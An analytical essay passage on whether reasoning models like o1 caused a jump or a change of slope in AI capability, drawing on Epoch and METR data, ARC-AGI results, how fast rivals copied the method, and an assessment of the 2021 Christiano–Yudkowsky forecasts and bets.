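| Earlier rate | Points a year | Gain to o1 | Jump |
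|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's fit from December 2021 | 8.3 | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| Epoch's line for models without reasoning | 6.4 | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 4.2 years | 3.7 years |

The lowest rate starts from OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. That was three points above Epoch's own trend line for the period, so progress over the next 15 months looks slow. The highest rate includes both the rise to GPT-4 and the pause after it. The middle rate includes some models released after o1, up to February 2025. The three baselines measure slightly different things, but with each of them the jump equals between one and four years of progress at the earlier rate, well below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

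These figures mix a sudden rise in level with a faster rate of increase afterward. Epoch separates the two by drawing one line for reasoning models and another for other models. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other is at about 132.6.

137.3 − 132.6 = 4.7 points

4.7 ÷ 6.4 ≈ 0.7 years, or about nine months of progress

The reasoning line then climbs by about 14 points a year instead of 6.4. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5, when the old trend would have reached only about 144. The record was about three years ahead of that trend, which would not have reached 162.5 until the spring of 2029. The jump at the start accounts for only nine months of that lead. Image recognition followed the same pattern after AlexNet, with a modest jump and then a much larger gain from the steeper slope.

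### When the acceleration began

In Epoch's fit to data from December 2021 onward, the best estimate for when the slope changed is 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it also ends before the release. If this is right, the acceleration was already under way when o1-preview came out.

However, the fit requires the earlier and later lines to meet, so it can find a bend in the trend but not a jump. If the record jumped in September, a bent line can match the higher scores afterward only by bending sooner. This effect could be large. Extended backward, the separate line for reasoning models crosses the other line in early February 2024, before anyone had released a reasoning model. A date in April is therefore compatible with a jump in September.

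The scores of non-reasoning models are better evidence that something had already changed. Their highest score rose by only 3.8 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 7.6 points in the eight months to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, or about 11 points a year. Developers may have improved these models with some of the techniques used for reasoning models, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is still evidence against attributing all of the acceleration to o1.

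Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) revisited the question using four measures: the index, the length of task that models can complete, a collection of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. The team fitted eight kinds of curve to early results and checked how well each predicted later ones. On the first three measures, the best forecasts came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. The line for reasoning models had a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI had acknowledged in earlier work that a real acceleration may be more gradual than a single break.

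WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. But the three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, the subject of a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky. A program can check answers in both fields, which makes both easy to use for reinforcement learning. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

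A more basic objection to the whole calculation is that index points may not all represent the same increment of capability. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The size of a point depends on the statistical model's assumptions. If index points above 130 represented smaller increments than those below, the table would overstate the years of progress. Measures with other units are therefore a useful check.

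### How quickly rivals followed

OpenAI tried to make o1 hard to copy, but rivals still released their own reasoning models. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. It published graphs of the model's performance and a few full examples of its reasoning, but not its training method, data or size.

| Date | Model | Days after o1-preview | What the developer disclosed |
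|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview | 69 | The model's full reasoning, but no method |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 | The model itself, but little about its training |
| 19 December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 | The model's reasoning, but no method |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | The model and a detailed paper |
| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 | 130 | A detailed paper, but not the model |

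The first three were early versions, and release dates alone don't show that they were as good as o1. DeepSeek-R1 is the better test. It scores 139.7 on Epoch's index, three points below the full o1. Among the models Epoch has scored, it was the first from another company to beat o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI had released in September. Epoch's line for the record score passed 139.7 in mid-November 2024, so R1 was about two months behind it.

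The DeepSeek and Moonshot papers also revealed how simple the method could be. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company describes giving a model problems with checkable answers and letting it write several attempts at each. A program rewards the correct ones. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to how it compares with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

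Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right attempts get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so the model learns to reason more like the two that worked. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

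This helps explain the timing. A model that solves a kind of problem once in a thousand attempts has less than a 1 per cent chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, compared with 57 per cent for a model that solves it once in ten. Several companies' ordinary models became good enough at about the same time. DeepSeek's first experiment of this kind raised its model's score on the AIME from 15.6 to 71 per cent without using any worked examples of reasoning.

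DeepSeek also provides something close to a controlled comparison, because it built R1 on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model it had released four weeks earlier. V3 scores 133.1.

139.7 − 133.1 = 6.6 points, or about one year of progress at the old rate

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 18 per cent more training compute in total than V3. A company that already had a good ordinary model could therefore gain a year's progress with fairly little extra compute. This helps explain why copying was so fast, but it complicates the test of the fourth premise, which attributes short leads to competition. Rivals may have caught up with o1 quickly because there were many of them, or because the idea took little compute to add to what they already had. An idea that required a new kind of chip or a model trained from scratch would take longer to copy, even in the same field.

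### How independent the rivals were

All of these models came after o1, so they don't show that the field would have found the idea as soon without OpenAI. In its paper, DeepSeek credits the o1 series with being first to show the benefit of longer reasoning. OpenAI had already made public that the approach worked. If Wiener's view of the atomic bomb also applies here, that was the most valuable part of the secret.

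But DeepSeek had already published the group comparison method in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, and had used it to make a model better at mathematics. This looks like the weak early version that the third premise predicts. Nobody outside OpenAI had yet scaled the idea up enough to show what it could do.

There is better evidence that DeepSeek and Moonshot worked independently of each other. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps or used a second model to grade each step. In papers published on the same day, both companies reported good results without either technique. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) reports a score of 77.5 per cent on the AIME, and DeepSeek reports 79.8 per cent for R1. This is a multiple discovery of the kind Merton described, except that both teams already knew a solution existed.

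It is harder to say how much DeepSeek learned directly from OpenAI's models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek may have trained on their output. When *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning, but accepted that the web pages in its training data may have included text generated by other companies' models. If copying did help, leads are short partly because selling access to a model lets rivals learn from it. That would still support the fourth premise, but not the idea that many teams are close to the same discovery.

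### Short leads and a persistent leader

Google passed the full o1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025. According to Epoch AI, o1's lead of just over three months was the second-longest on the index, after GPT-4's lead of about a year. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024 and that models typically led for about seven weeks.

Leads have been short, but some companies have held them more often than others. Epoch lists 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, and ten of them are OpenAI's. Between GPT-4's release and September 2024, three of the five models that held the record were OpenAI's. Part of the company's large share since then may come from selling expensive "Pro" versions, which often score slightly higher than the standard ones. But OpenAI, which introduced the method, also lost its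 lead several times and kept regaining it. This history fits the claim that leads are short better than the stronger claim that a discoverer gains no lasting advantage.

The gap also depends on which rivals we count. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps from four to 14 months. It also finds that the best models anyone can download have trailed the best private ones by an average of four months since January 2026. These delays would matter if AI began to improve itself within weeks. At the present rate of 14 points a year, a seven-month lag is about eight points, so a follower can copy every advance and still be well behind.

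### Longer tasks instead of higher scores

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress in a more concrete unit. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. The horizons below come from an earlier edition of METR's results, as published by Epoch AI, and the index scores come from Epoch AI's latest figures.

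| Model | Release | Reasoning model | Index | Horizon in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126.2 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 130.0 | 19 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | 135.8 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | No | 134.3 | 30 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | No | 133.1 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 139.7 | 27 |
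| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Yes | 141.8 | 56 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 147.1 | 91 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 150.0 | 137 |

The jump almost disappears on this measure. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the horizon doubled every eight and a half months. It then slightly more than doubled in the six months to o1:

1.07 doublings × 8.5 months ≈ 9 months of progress at the earlier rate

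9 − 6 months that actually passed = a jump of 3 months

o1-preview was slightly below the earlier trend, and an ordinary model from Anthropic beat it a month later. The confidence intervals are wide enough to reverse this order, since o1-preview's horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 41 minutes. Still, someone who watched only METR's measure in autumn 2024 would have had little reason to think that anything unusual had happened.

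The trend steepened soon afterward. OpenAI's o3, released four months after o1, had more than twice its horizon, a rate of doubling about every three months. An early version of a new method may therefore look ordinary on the measure closest to practical work even when it is already well ahead on exam questions.

The copies also look weaker on METR's measure than on the index. R1 scores above the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the index but has a shorter horizon. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 reached 31 minutes, a month after o3 reached 91. DeepSeek reproduced o1's reasoning on mathematical problems within 130 days but took much longer to match the leaders on long tasks.

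### Single tests that leapt

Scores on some individual benchmarks rose far more abruptly than the index. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle requires the solver to work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet, who designed it, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that language models had taken four years to get from 0 per cent with GPT-3 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o. In December 2024 a preview of o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent when OpenAI let it use 172 times as much compute.

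o3's lower score was roughly 20 points ahead of the best existing systems, which were programs built specially for these puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024: Technical Report* describes a contest for such programs, in which the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent during 2024. The contest used a different set of hidden puzzles and allowed much less compute, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Leaving these programs out would put o3's lead at about 70 points, or more than 50 years of progress at the earlier rate of a little over one percentage point a year. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on some of the public practice puzzles. The version it released in April 2025 scored 53 per cent at its medium setting, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

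ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, gives models unfamiliar games to play without instructions. People can solve all of the games. The ARC-AGI-3 scores below come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (all 2026). The index scores come from two editions of Epoch's index, which differ by about a point.

| Model | Date of ARC-AGI-3 score | Index | ARC-AGI-3 |
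|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 155 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 162 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 62.7% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 99.9 per cent. The foundation confirmed that figure, but with software that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model remembers during a game. With the standard software, the model scored 62.7 per cent, which the foundation treats as the fair comparison with other models. The software alone made a difference of 37 points, so a leap on a benchmark can come partly from the software used to run the model.

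A leap on a test is also compatible with steady progress in ability. To build its mathematics index, Epoch assumed that a model's chance of answering a question correctly follows an S-shaped curve:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. If all the questions on a test are equally difficult and a is 0.5 for each index point, the score rises from 5 to 95 per cent as ability rises by about 12 points. That takes about 22 months at the old rate and ten months at the new one. Outside that range of ability, the score hardly changes.

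The ARC-AGI-3 results are consistent with such a curve. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, the index rose by about 11 points, while the ARC-AGI-3 score rose from almost zero to nearly two thirds. Designers of new benchmarks choose problems that current models fail, so most new tests start at the flat bottom of the curve, before the steep section. A general index averages tests at different stages of the curve, which hides the jumps on individual tests.

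Because the index is an average, it could rise along a straight line while a skill that a model needs to break into computers or design a weapon goes from useless to reliable within a year. A steady rise in the index is therefore no reassurance to people whose safety depends on whether models have that skill. The index supports the smoothing argument for general performance, but it doesn't show that each new ability will arrive gradually.

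### The newest models

The straight line has continued. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an index score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, close to the 165.3 that Epoch's line gives for its release date. Astra led in mathematics with 170, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering with 167, three points ahead of Astra. The line projects a record of 168 for 12 November 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 164.5 to 174.1.

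Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models that month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 per cent on a demanding software test, compared with 56.3 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 65.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places it second to Fable 5.2 on a separate index, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores slightly lower. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, released less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, matches that model at about 15 per cent of the cost per task.

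These two models also top Epoch's index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on tasks taken from Epoch's own work. Naam argues more broadly, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real research tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart had implied. If he is right, the slope may have changed much less in ordinary work than on tests.

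METR's measure is reaching its limits. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to a second-hand account of their results in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That would be more than twice the rate between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

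A second acceleration may have begun since. In October 2026, METR investigated Anthropic's progress, with access to unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI systems doing AI research. Globaia notes that the estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the index and that METR asked the public to trust its judgment more than would be ideal. Public models alone show much less sign of an acceleration, since GPT-6 Astra was almost exactly on the earlier trend line for reasoning models. If the estimate is right, the trend can steepen again without a new paradigm.

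### One idea or a change across the field

A defender of the smoothing argument can point out that the new approach brought a jump of between three months and four years, depending on the measure. Other companies had working versions within ten weeks and published the recipe within 19 weeks, and nobody gained a decisive lead. After the first few months, anybody could plot the new trend line, and it has been a good guide to the record for two years. On this reading, reasoning models changed the slope of progress for the whole field.

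The critic can accept all of that and still claim the more important point. The rate of progress roughly doubled, and the field's funding and size did not reveal in advance that it would. A forecast that extended the older trend line from the summer of 2024 would have been about three years behind actual progress by June 2026. Fast copying did not prevent this, and by spreading the method to every leading company, it probably sped up the whole field. The fourth premise limits how far one company can get ahead of its rivals, but not how fast they can all advance together.

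The critic's case is weaker on what caused the faster progress. OpenAI introduced o1 around the time developers were increasing reinforcement learning and the compute models use to answer questions, and Epoch AI says its data can't cleanly separate the effects of these changes. Progress also sped up among models without reasoning training. R1's advantage over V3 suggests that the reasoning method itself was worth about a year's progress at first, but part of the faster progress since then must come from the money and computing power companies have put into extending it.

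We can at least estimate how much the date of the discovery mattered. Suppose nobody had found the method until a year later, and progress had continued at 6.4 points a year in the meantime. If the same jump and the same faster rate had then followed, the record would be lower by one year's difference between the two slopes:

14.2 − 6.4 = 7.8 points

7.8 ÷ 14.2 ≈ 0.55 years, or between six and seven months at the new rate

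So finding the idea a year later would have set today's models back by about half a year. DeepSeek had the main ingredients by February 2024, so a delay much longer than a year seems unlikely.

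## The forecasts made in 2021 and their results

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued three years before reasoning models appeared, so neither could fit his position to them. They also made several forecasts that people can now check. Some are relevant to the smoothing argument, but others mainly test how well someone guessed a number, and people can guess badly for reasons unrelated to how discoveries arrive.

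### Would progress become less jumpy?

In September 2021 Christiano said that deep learning was already reasonably predictable and becoming more so, and he expected this to continue. He thought each new change in network design was having a smaller effect, as the law of large numbers would suggest. But he gave no number or date, so anyone scoring the forecast must first choose a measure.

Cotra proposed a test at the time. She would plot the score on each of a set of benchmarks against model size, then count how many of the trends broke upward within two or three years. Plotting against size instead of date excludes sudden gains that a company gets just by training a much bigger model. Christiano said that any big break in such a trend would be significant evidence. His forecast was about change over time, so a proper test would repeat the count for several periods and check whether breaks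 became rarer as the field grew.

Yudkowsky was reluctant to bet on this. He doubted that they would agree on what counted as a break in a trend, and he expected most measurable trends to continue in the short run, partly because researchers work to improve benchmark scores.

The existing data allow only a rough comparison of jumps. AlexNet was three to six years ahead of the earlier trend in 2012, the transformer roughly three to four years ahead in 2017, and reasoning models between three months and four years ahead in 2024. These figures are compatible with jumps getting smaller, but they come from different measures, and three events can't establish a trend. Jumps measured in years also shrink as ordinary progress speeds up.

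Even a quiet period would prove little. AlexNet and the transformer were two jumps of at least three years in the decade from 2012 to 2021. Suppose such jumps arrive at random and their rate has not changed:

Expected number in the next five years: 2 ÷ 10 × 5 = 1

Chance of none in the next five years: e^(−1) ≈ 37 per cent

One of Christiano's supporting figures now looks too low. He thought a well-tuned LSTM would need only about three times as much compute as a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues later measured larger gaps that widened with scale, but they used a plain LSTM, which careful tuning might have improved.

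### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students try to prove the answers to six hard problems. In early 2022, Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* described a disagreement from the previous November about whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the usual time limits.

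Christiano put the chance at 8 per cent. Yudkowsky put it at at least 16 per cent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined as problem 6 unless the problems' subjects suggested otherwise. A bronze or silver medal would not have surprised him.

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced an experimental language model that had solved five of the six problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that both models solved the same five, which was just enough for gold, and failed on problem 6. According to OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025), the company's model had two 4.5-hour sessions, no tools and no internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

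The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* includes a statement, apparently by Christiano, of the terms on which he would concede. He would accept a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had answered enough questions fully correctly. The AI could write many proofs but had to choose one to submit for scoring. A commenter under the original post reports that the market resolved to yes and that Christiano confirmed the result. Yudkowsky therefore won, though the two models' failure on problem 6 was consistent with Christiano's other forecast.

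Christiano had agreed in advance how much credit the winner should get. When two people forecast the same event, the evidence in favour of one of them is the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened:

If an AI won gold: 16 ÷ 8 = 2, or one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky

If no AI won gold: 92 ÷ 84 ≈ 1.1, or about an eighth of a bit for Christiano

One bit of evidence doubles the odds. Someone who thought the two men equally likely to be the better guide should now favour Yudkowsky by 2:1, a 67 per cent chance. Someone who gave Yudkowsky a 20 per cent chance should move from odds of 1:4 to 2:4, or 33 per cent.

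The change is modest because Yudkowsky didn't expect a gold medal either. If he had said 80 per cent, the same result would have multiplied his odds by ten. Christiano invited him to name a higher number so he could earn more credit. Other people did better than both men. One commenter gave 30 per cent, and another found the prediction market at 58 per cent and bet it down to 40.

Even a doubling may be too much. A commenter objected that neither man had put much effort into the question, so the result tested their quick guesses more than their theories of AI. Christiano agreed that it was reasonable not to update much. The outcome was also partly luck, because models of almost the same ability could have failed one more problem and won silver, which would have given Christiano a small gain.

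Christiano nevertheless planned to change his views noticeably if he lost. He said he might raise his chance of a fast takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, and his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent. The first change would multiply the odds by about 2.3 and the second by two. He thought a gold medal would suggest that social facts and engineering effort limit takeoff more than slow scaling does.

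He did not think it would be much evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded areas, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. That was a fair description of the field in early 2022, but the medals came from two of the richest companies in AI, and Wei said that OpenAI had not used a narrow, task-specific method. A crowded field had produced a general method that also worked on theorem proving, so anyone who followed only theorem proving would have had little warning.

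By July 2025, the medal was roughly what recent progress implied, rather than a jump. Epoch AI argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. Christiano was surprised because he had made his forecast more than three years earlier, before reasoning models sped up progress. His loss is evidence that long-range forecasts can fail when the rate of progress changes. It is much weaker evidence against gradual progress, especially as two companies reached the same score in the same month.

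### Revenue from coding tools

In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky also came close to betting on how much money OpenAI's new product, Codex, would make. Christiano roughly predicted that its revenue would rise quickly to somewhere below $10 million a year, then double every year. He thought the product would be worth only a modest amount relative to the research behind it.

If we generously start from the full $10 million in 2022, the sketch gives:

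$10 million × 2^4 = $160 million in 2026

OpenAI has since used the name Codex for newer models, so it makes more sense to compare the sketch with AI coding tools in general. Companies often report total revenue without separating coding, but the totals are large enough to show how far off the sketch was. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that Anthropic's annualized revenue was above $65 billion by the end of July. For the sketch to hold at Anthropic alone, coding tools would have to make up less than 0.25 per cent of that revenue, and several other companies also sell them.

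If coding brought Anthropic a tenth of its revenue, or $6.5 billion, that would be 650 times the starting figure. Revenue would have doubled 9.3 times, or about every five months instead of every year.

This is a large error about the growth rate. Yudkowsky had proposed a different test, in which Christiano would win if Codex's income followed a smooth exponential curve and Yudkowsky would win if it looked jumpier. An exponential curve that doubles every five months is just as smooth as one that doubles every year. Yudkowsky also said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or programmers adopted it everywhere within two. He had not predicted the boom, so he gets little credit for it.

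There is some evidence of sudden jumps, though it covers Anthropic's whole business. According to Clubic's *"It surprised us"* (May 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, while the company had planned for tenfold.

Actual growth in the quarter: 80^(1/4) ≈ 3 times

Planned growth in the quarter: 10^(1/4) ≈ 1.8 times

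Even the people with the best view of the business did not predict this sudden rise in income. Epoch's index of general ability stayed close to its existing trend over the same period, so income can rise suddenly while capability rises steadily. Yudkowsky's argument about thresholds of usefulness would lead us to expect this. Christiano expected usefulness to rise smoothly, but he admitted that slow adoption could hide jumps in capability. Adoption can also cause jumps in income when capability has not jumped.

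### Nvidia and the arrival of rivals

Nvidia designs most of the graphics chips that companies use to train AI. In 2021 Christiano thought it was selling them for about ten times what they cost to make. Yudkowsky remarked that this didn't sound much like Christiano's view of the world, in which large rewards attract competitors.

Christiano answered that the rewards for competing with Nvidia had been small until recently. Nvidia had not sold many chips for purposes other than games, so its research budget was large relative to what a rival could win. Now that the market was growing, he expected competitors to arrive. He thought Google's AI chips were already about as good as Nvidia's. He predicted that Nvidia would not be able to keep its markup, that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, and that buyers would eventually move away from graphics chips.

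He had lost an earlier version of this bet over the previous year, when the chip companies he had bought in place of Nvidia rose by 50 per cent and Nvidia rose by 70 per cent. He said this made him like the bet more for the following year. He also admitted that he had wrongly expected Google to compete harder for Nvidia's customers.

Five years later, there is little sign that Nvidia has lost ground as predicted. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026) reports that sales rose 106 per cent in a year, and that data centres accounted for $89 billion of the total. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* reports that those four companies planned to increase their capital spending by 77 per cent. The periods don't match exactly, and Nvidia has other customers. But if rivals were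 taking its business or forcing it to cut prices, we would expect its sales to grow more slowly than its customers' budgets.

The forecast looks wrong as a claim about the next few years. But sales don't measure the markup directly, and Christiano gave no deadline for the move away from graphics chips, so part of it could still come true.

This is the clearest failure among the forecasts that bear on the smoothing argument, because it concerns the fourth premise. Catching up with Nvidia has offered an enormous and obvious reward, which some of the richest companies in the world have wanted. Rivals have probably been slower to catch up with Nvidia than with o1 because they have more to copy. DeepSeek could add a training method to a model it already had, whereas a chip company needs a design, software developed over years that customers rely on, and space in a factory that can make the chips.

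Yudkowsky had also noted that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, held an advantage its competitors didn't share, even though they were investing billions. Intel had held a similar advantage before it. If the next paradigm needs special hardware, whoever has it could lead for years. But a long lead does not imply a jump, because a company can stay ahead of its rivals for a decade while improving its products by a similar amount each year.

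### A tenfold rise in spending

Christiano had said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if people went from spending $100 billion on research in all of history to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

Spending has grown very fast, but much more slowly than that. The four companies' capital spending was about $410 billion in 2025, and Tom's Hardware reports that they plan to spend $725 billion in 2026. These sums pay for buildings, chips and equipment, much of which is used to serve customers. They differ from research budgets, which also include salaries.

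A simple formula shows how steep the rise would have to be. If spending multiplies by a constant factor g every year, then:

This year's spending ÷ all earlier spending = g − 1

With growth of 77 per cent a year, g is 1.77, so each year's spending equals 77 per cent of all earlier spending. To meet Christiano's condition, a year's spending would have to be ten times all earlier spending, which means growing elevenfold in a year. Research budgets may have grown faster than capital spending, but they would need to have grown far faster to come close to meeting the condition.

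Christiano's expectations did best on spending. He expected research investment to reach trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky said this seemed "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model, because he expected regulation to keep AI from earning enough to attract that much money. Yudkowsky thought that particular AGI projects passing $50 billion would be slight evidence for Christiano's view. He guessed that Christiano's view would have predicted a $10 trillion project perhaps 20 times more strongly than his own. The four companies' totals fall well short of $10 trillion and don't show what any one project costs, but they are some evidence for Christiano's view.

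However, the condition applies to the whole field, while Yudkowsky was worried about a single approach within it. He imagined somebody spending $1 billion on the path that leads to AGI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. This could happen in a year when total spending hardly changed. Steady growth in total spending therefore supports the first premise but does not rule out a sudden rush into a neglected approach.

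### Why Yudkowsky gave few dates

Most of these forecasts are Christiano's, because Yudkowsky was unwilling to make many. Christiano offered to bet on almost any quantity, including benchmark scores, wages, the size of industries and the value of language models. Yudkowsky was confident about where AI would end up, but replied that he didn't claim to know much about the years before AGI.

He also thought that both men would make short-term forecasts in the same way, by extending the trend or asking someone with a good record. He expected some trends to break upward but couldn't say which, and he admitted that in 2015 he could not have picked Go as one of them, so he would have needed to bet on many trends at once. The events that separated the two views most clearly tended to come too late to settle the disagreement, and if he was right about how AI would end, nobody would be alive to pay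 him. Under the Olympiad post, he listed some events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right than if he was, including a doubling of the world economy within four years and $10 trillion spent on training a single model.

Christiano accepted that two people could disagree about the end and agree about everything before it. But if their views make the same predictions, neither can have a better record, and he objected that Yudkowsky was claiming one by saying that people who reason like Christiano are repeatedly proved wrong.

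One of Yudkowsky's own examples is doubtful. He remembered forecasters giving AlphaGo a 20 per cent chance against Lee Sedol, but a commenter checked two forecasting sites and found 65 per cent on one and 64 per cent on the other just before the match. Yudkowsky may have had another source in mind, but on those figures AlphaGo's win was not much of a surprise. The surprise had come earlier, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui.

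Yudkowsky made one fairly specific prediction about paradigms. He and Christiano both thought GPT-3 didn't really understand what was going on, and both expected later models to overcome this. Yudkowsky expected this to require a big innovation in network design, while Christiano thought more layers would be enough, perhaps with a change in what the model was trained to optimise.

DeepSeek-R1 fits Christiano's description better, because its gain over DeepSeek-V3 came from different training, not a new network design. But Yudkowsky had warned that some odd trick might work much better than he expected, and he counted several existing techniques as big changes. Christiano pointed out that big changes were already arriving more than once a year by this standard, which makes Yudkowsky's prediction hard to prove wrong.
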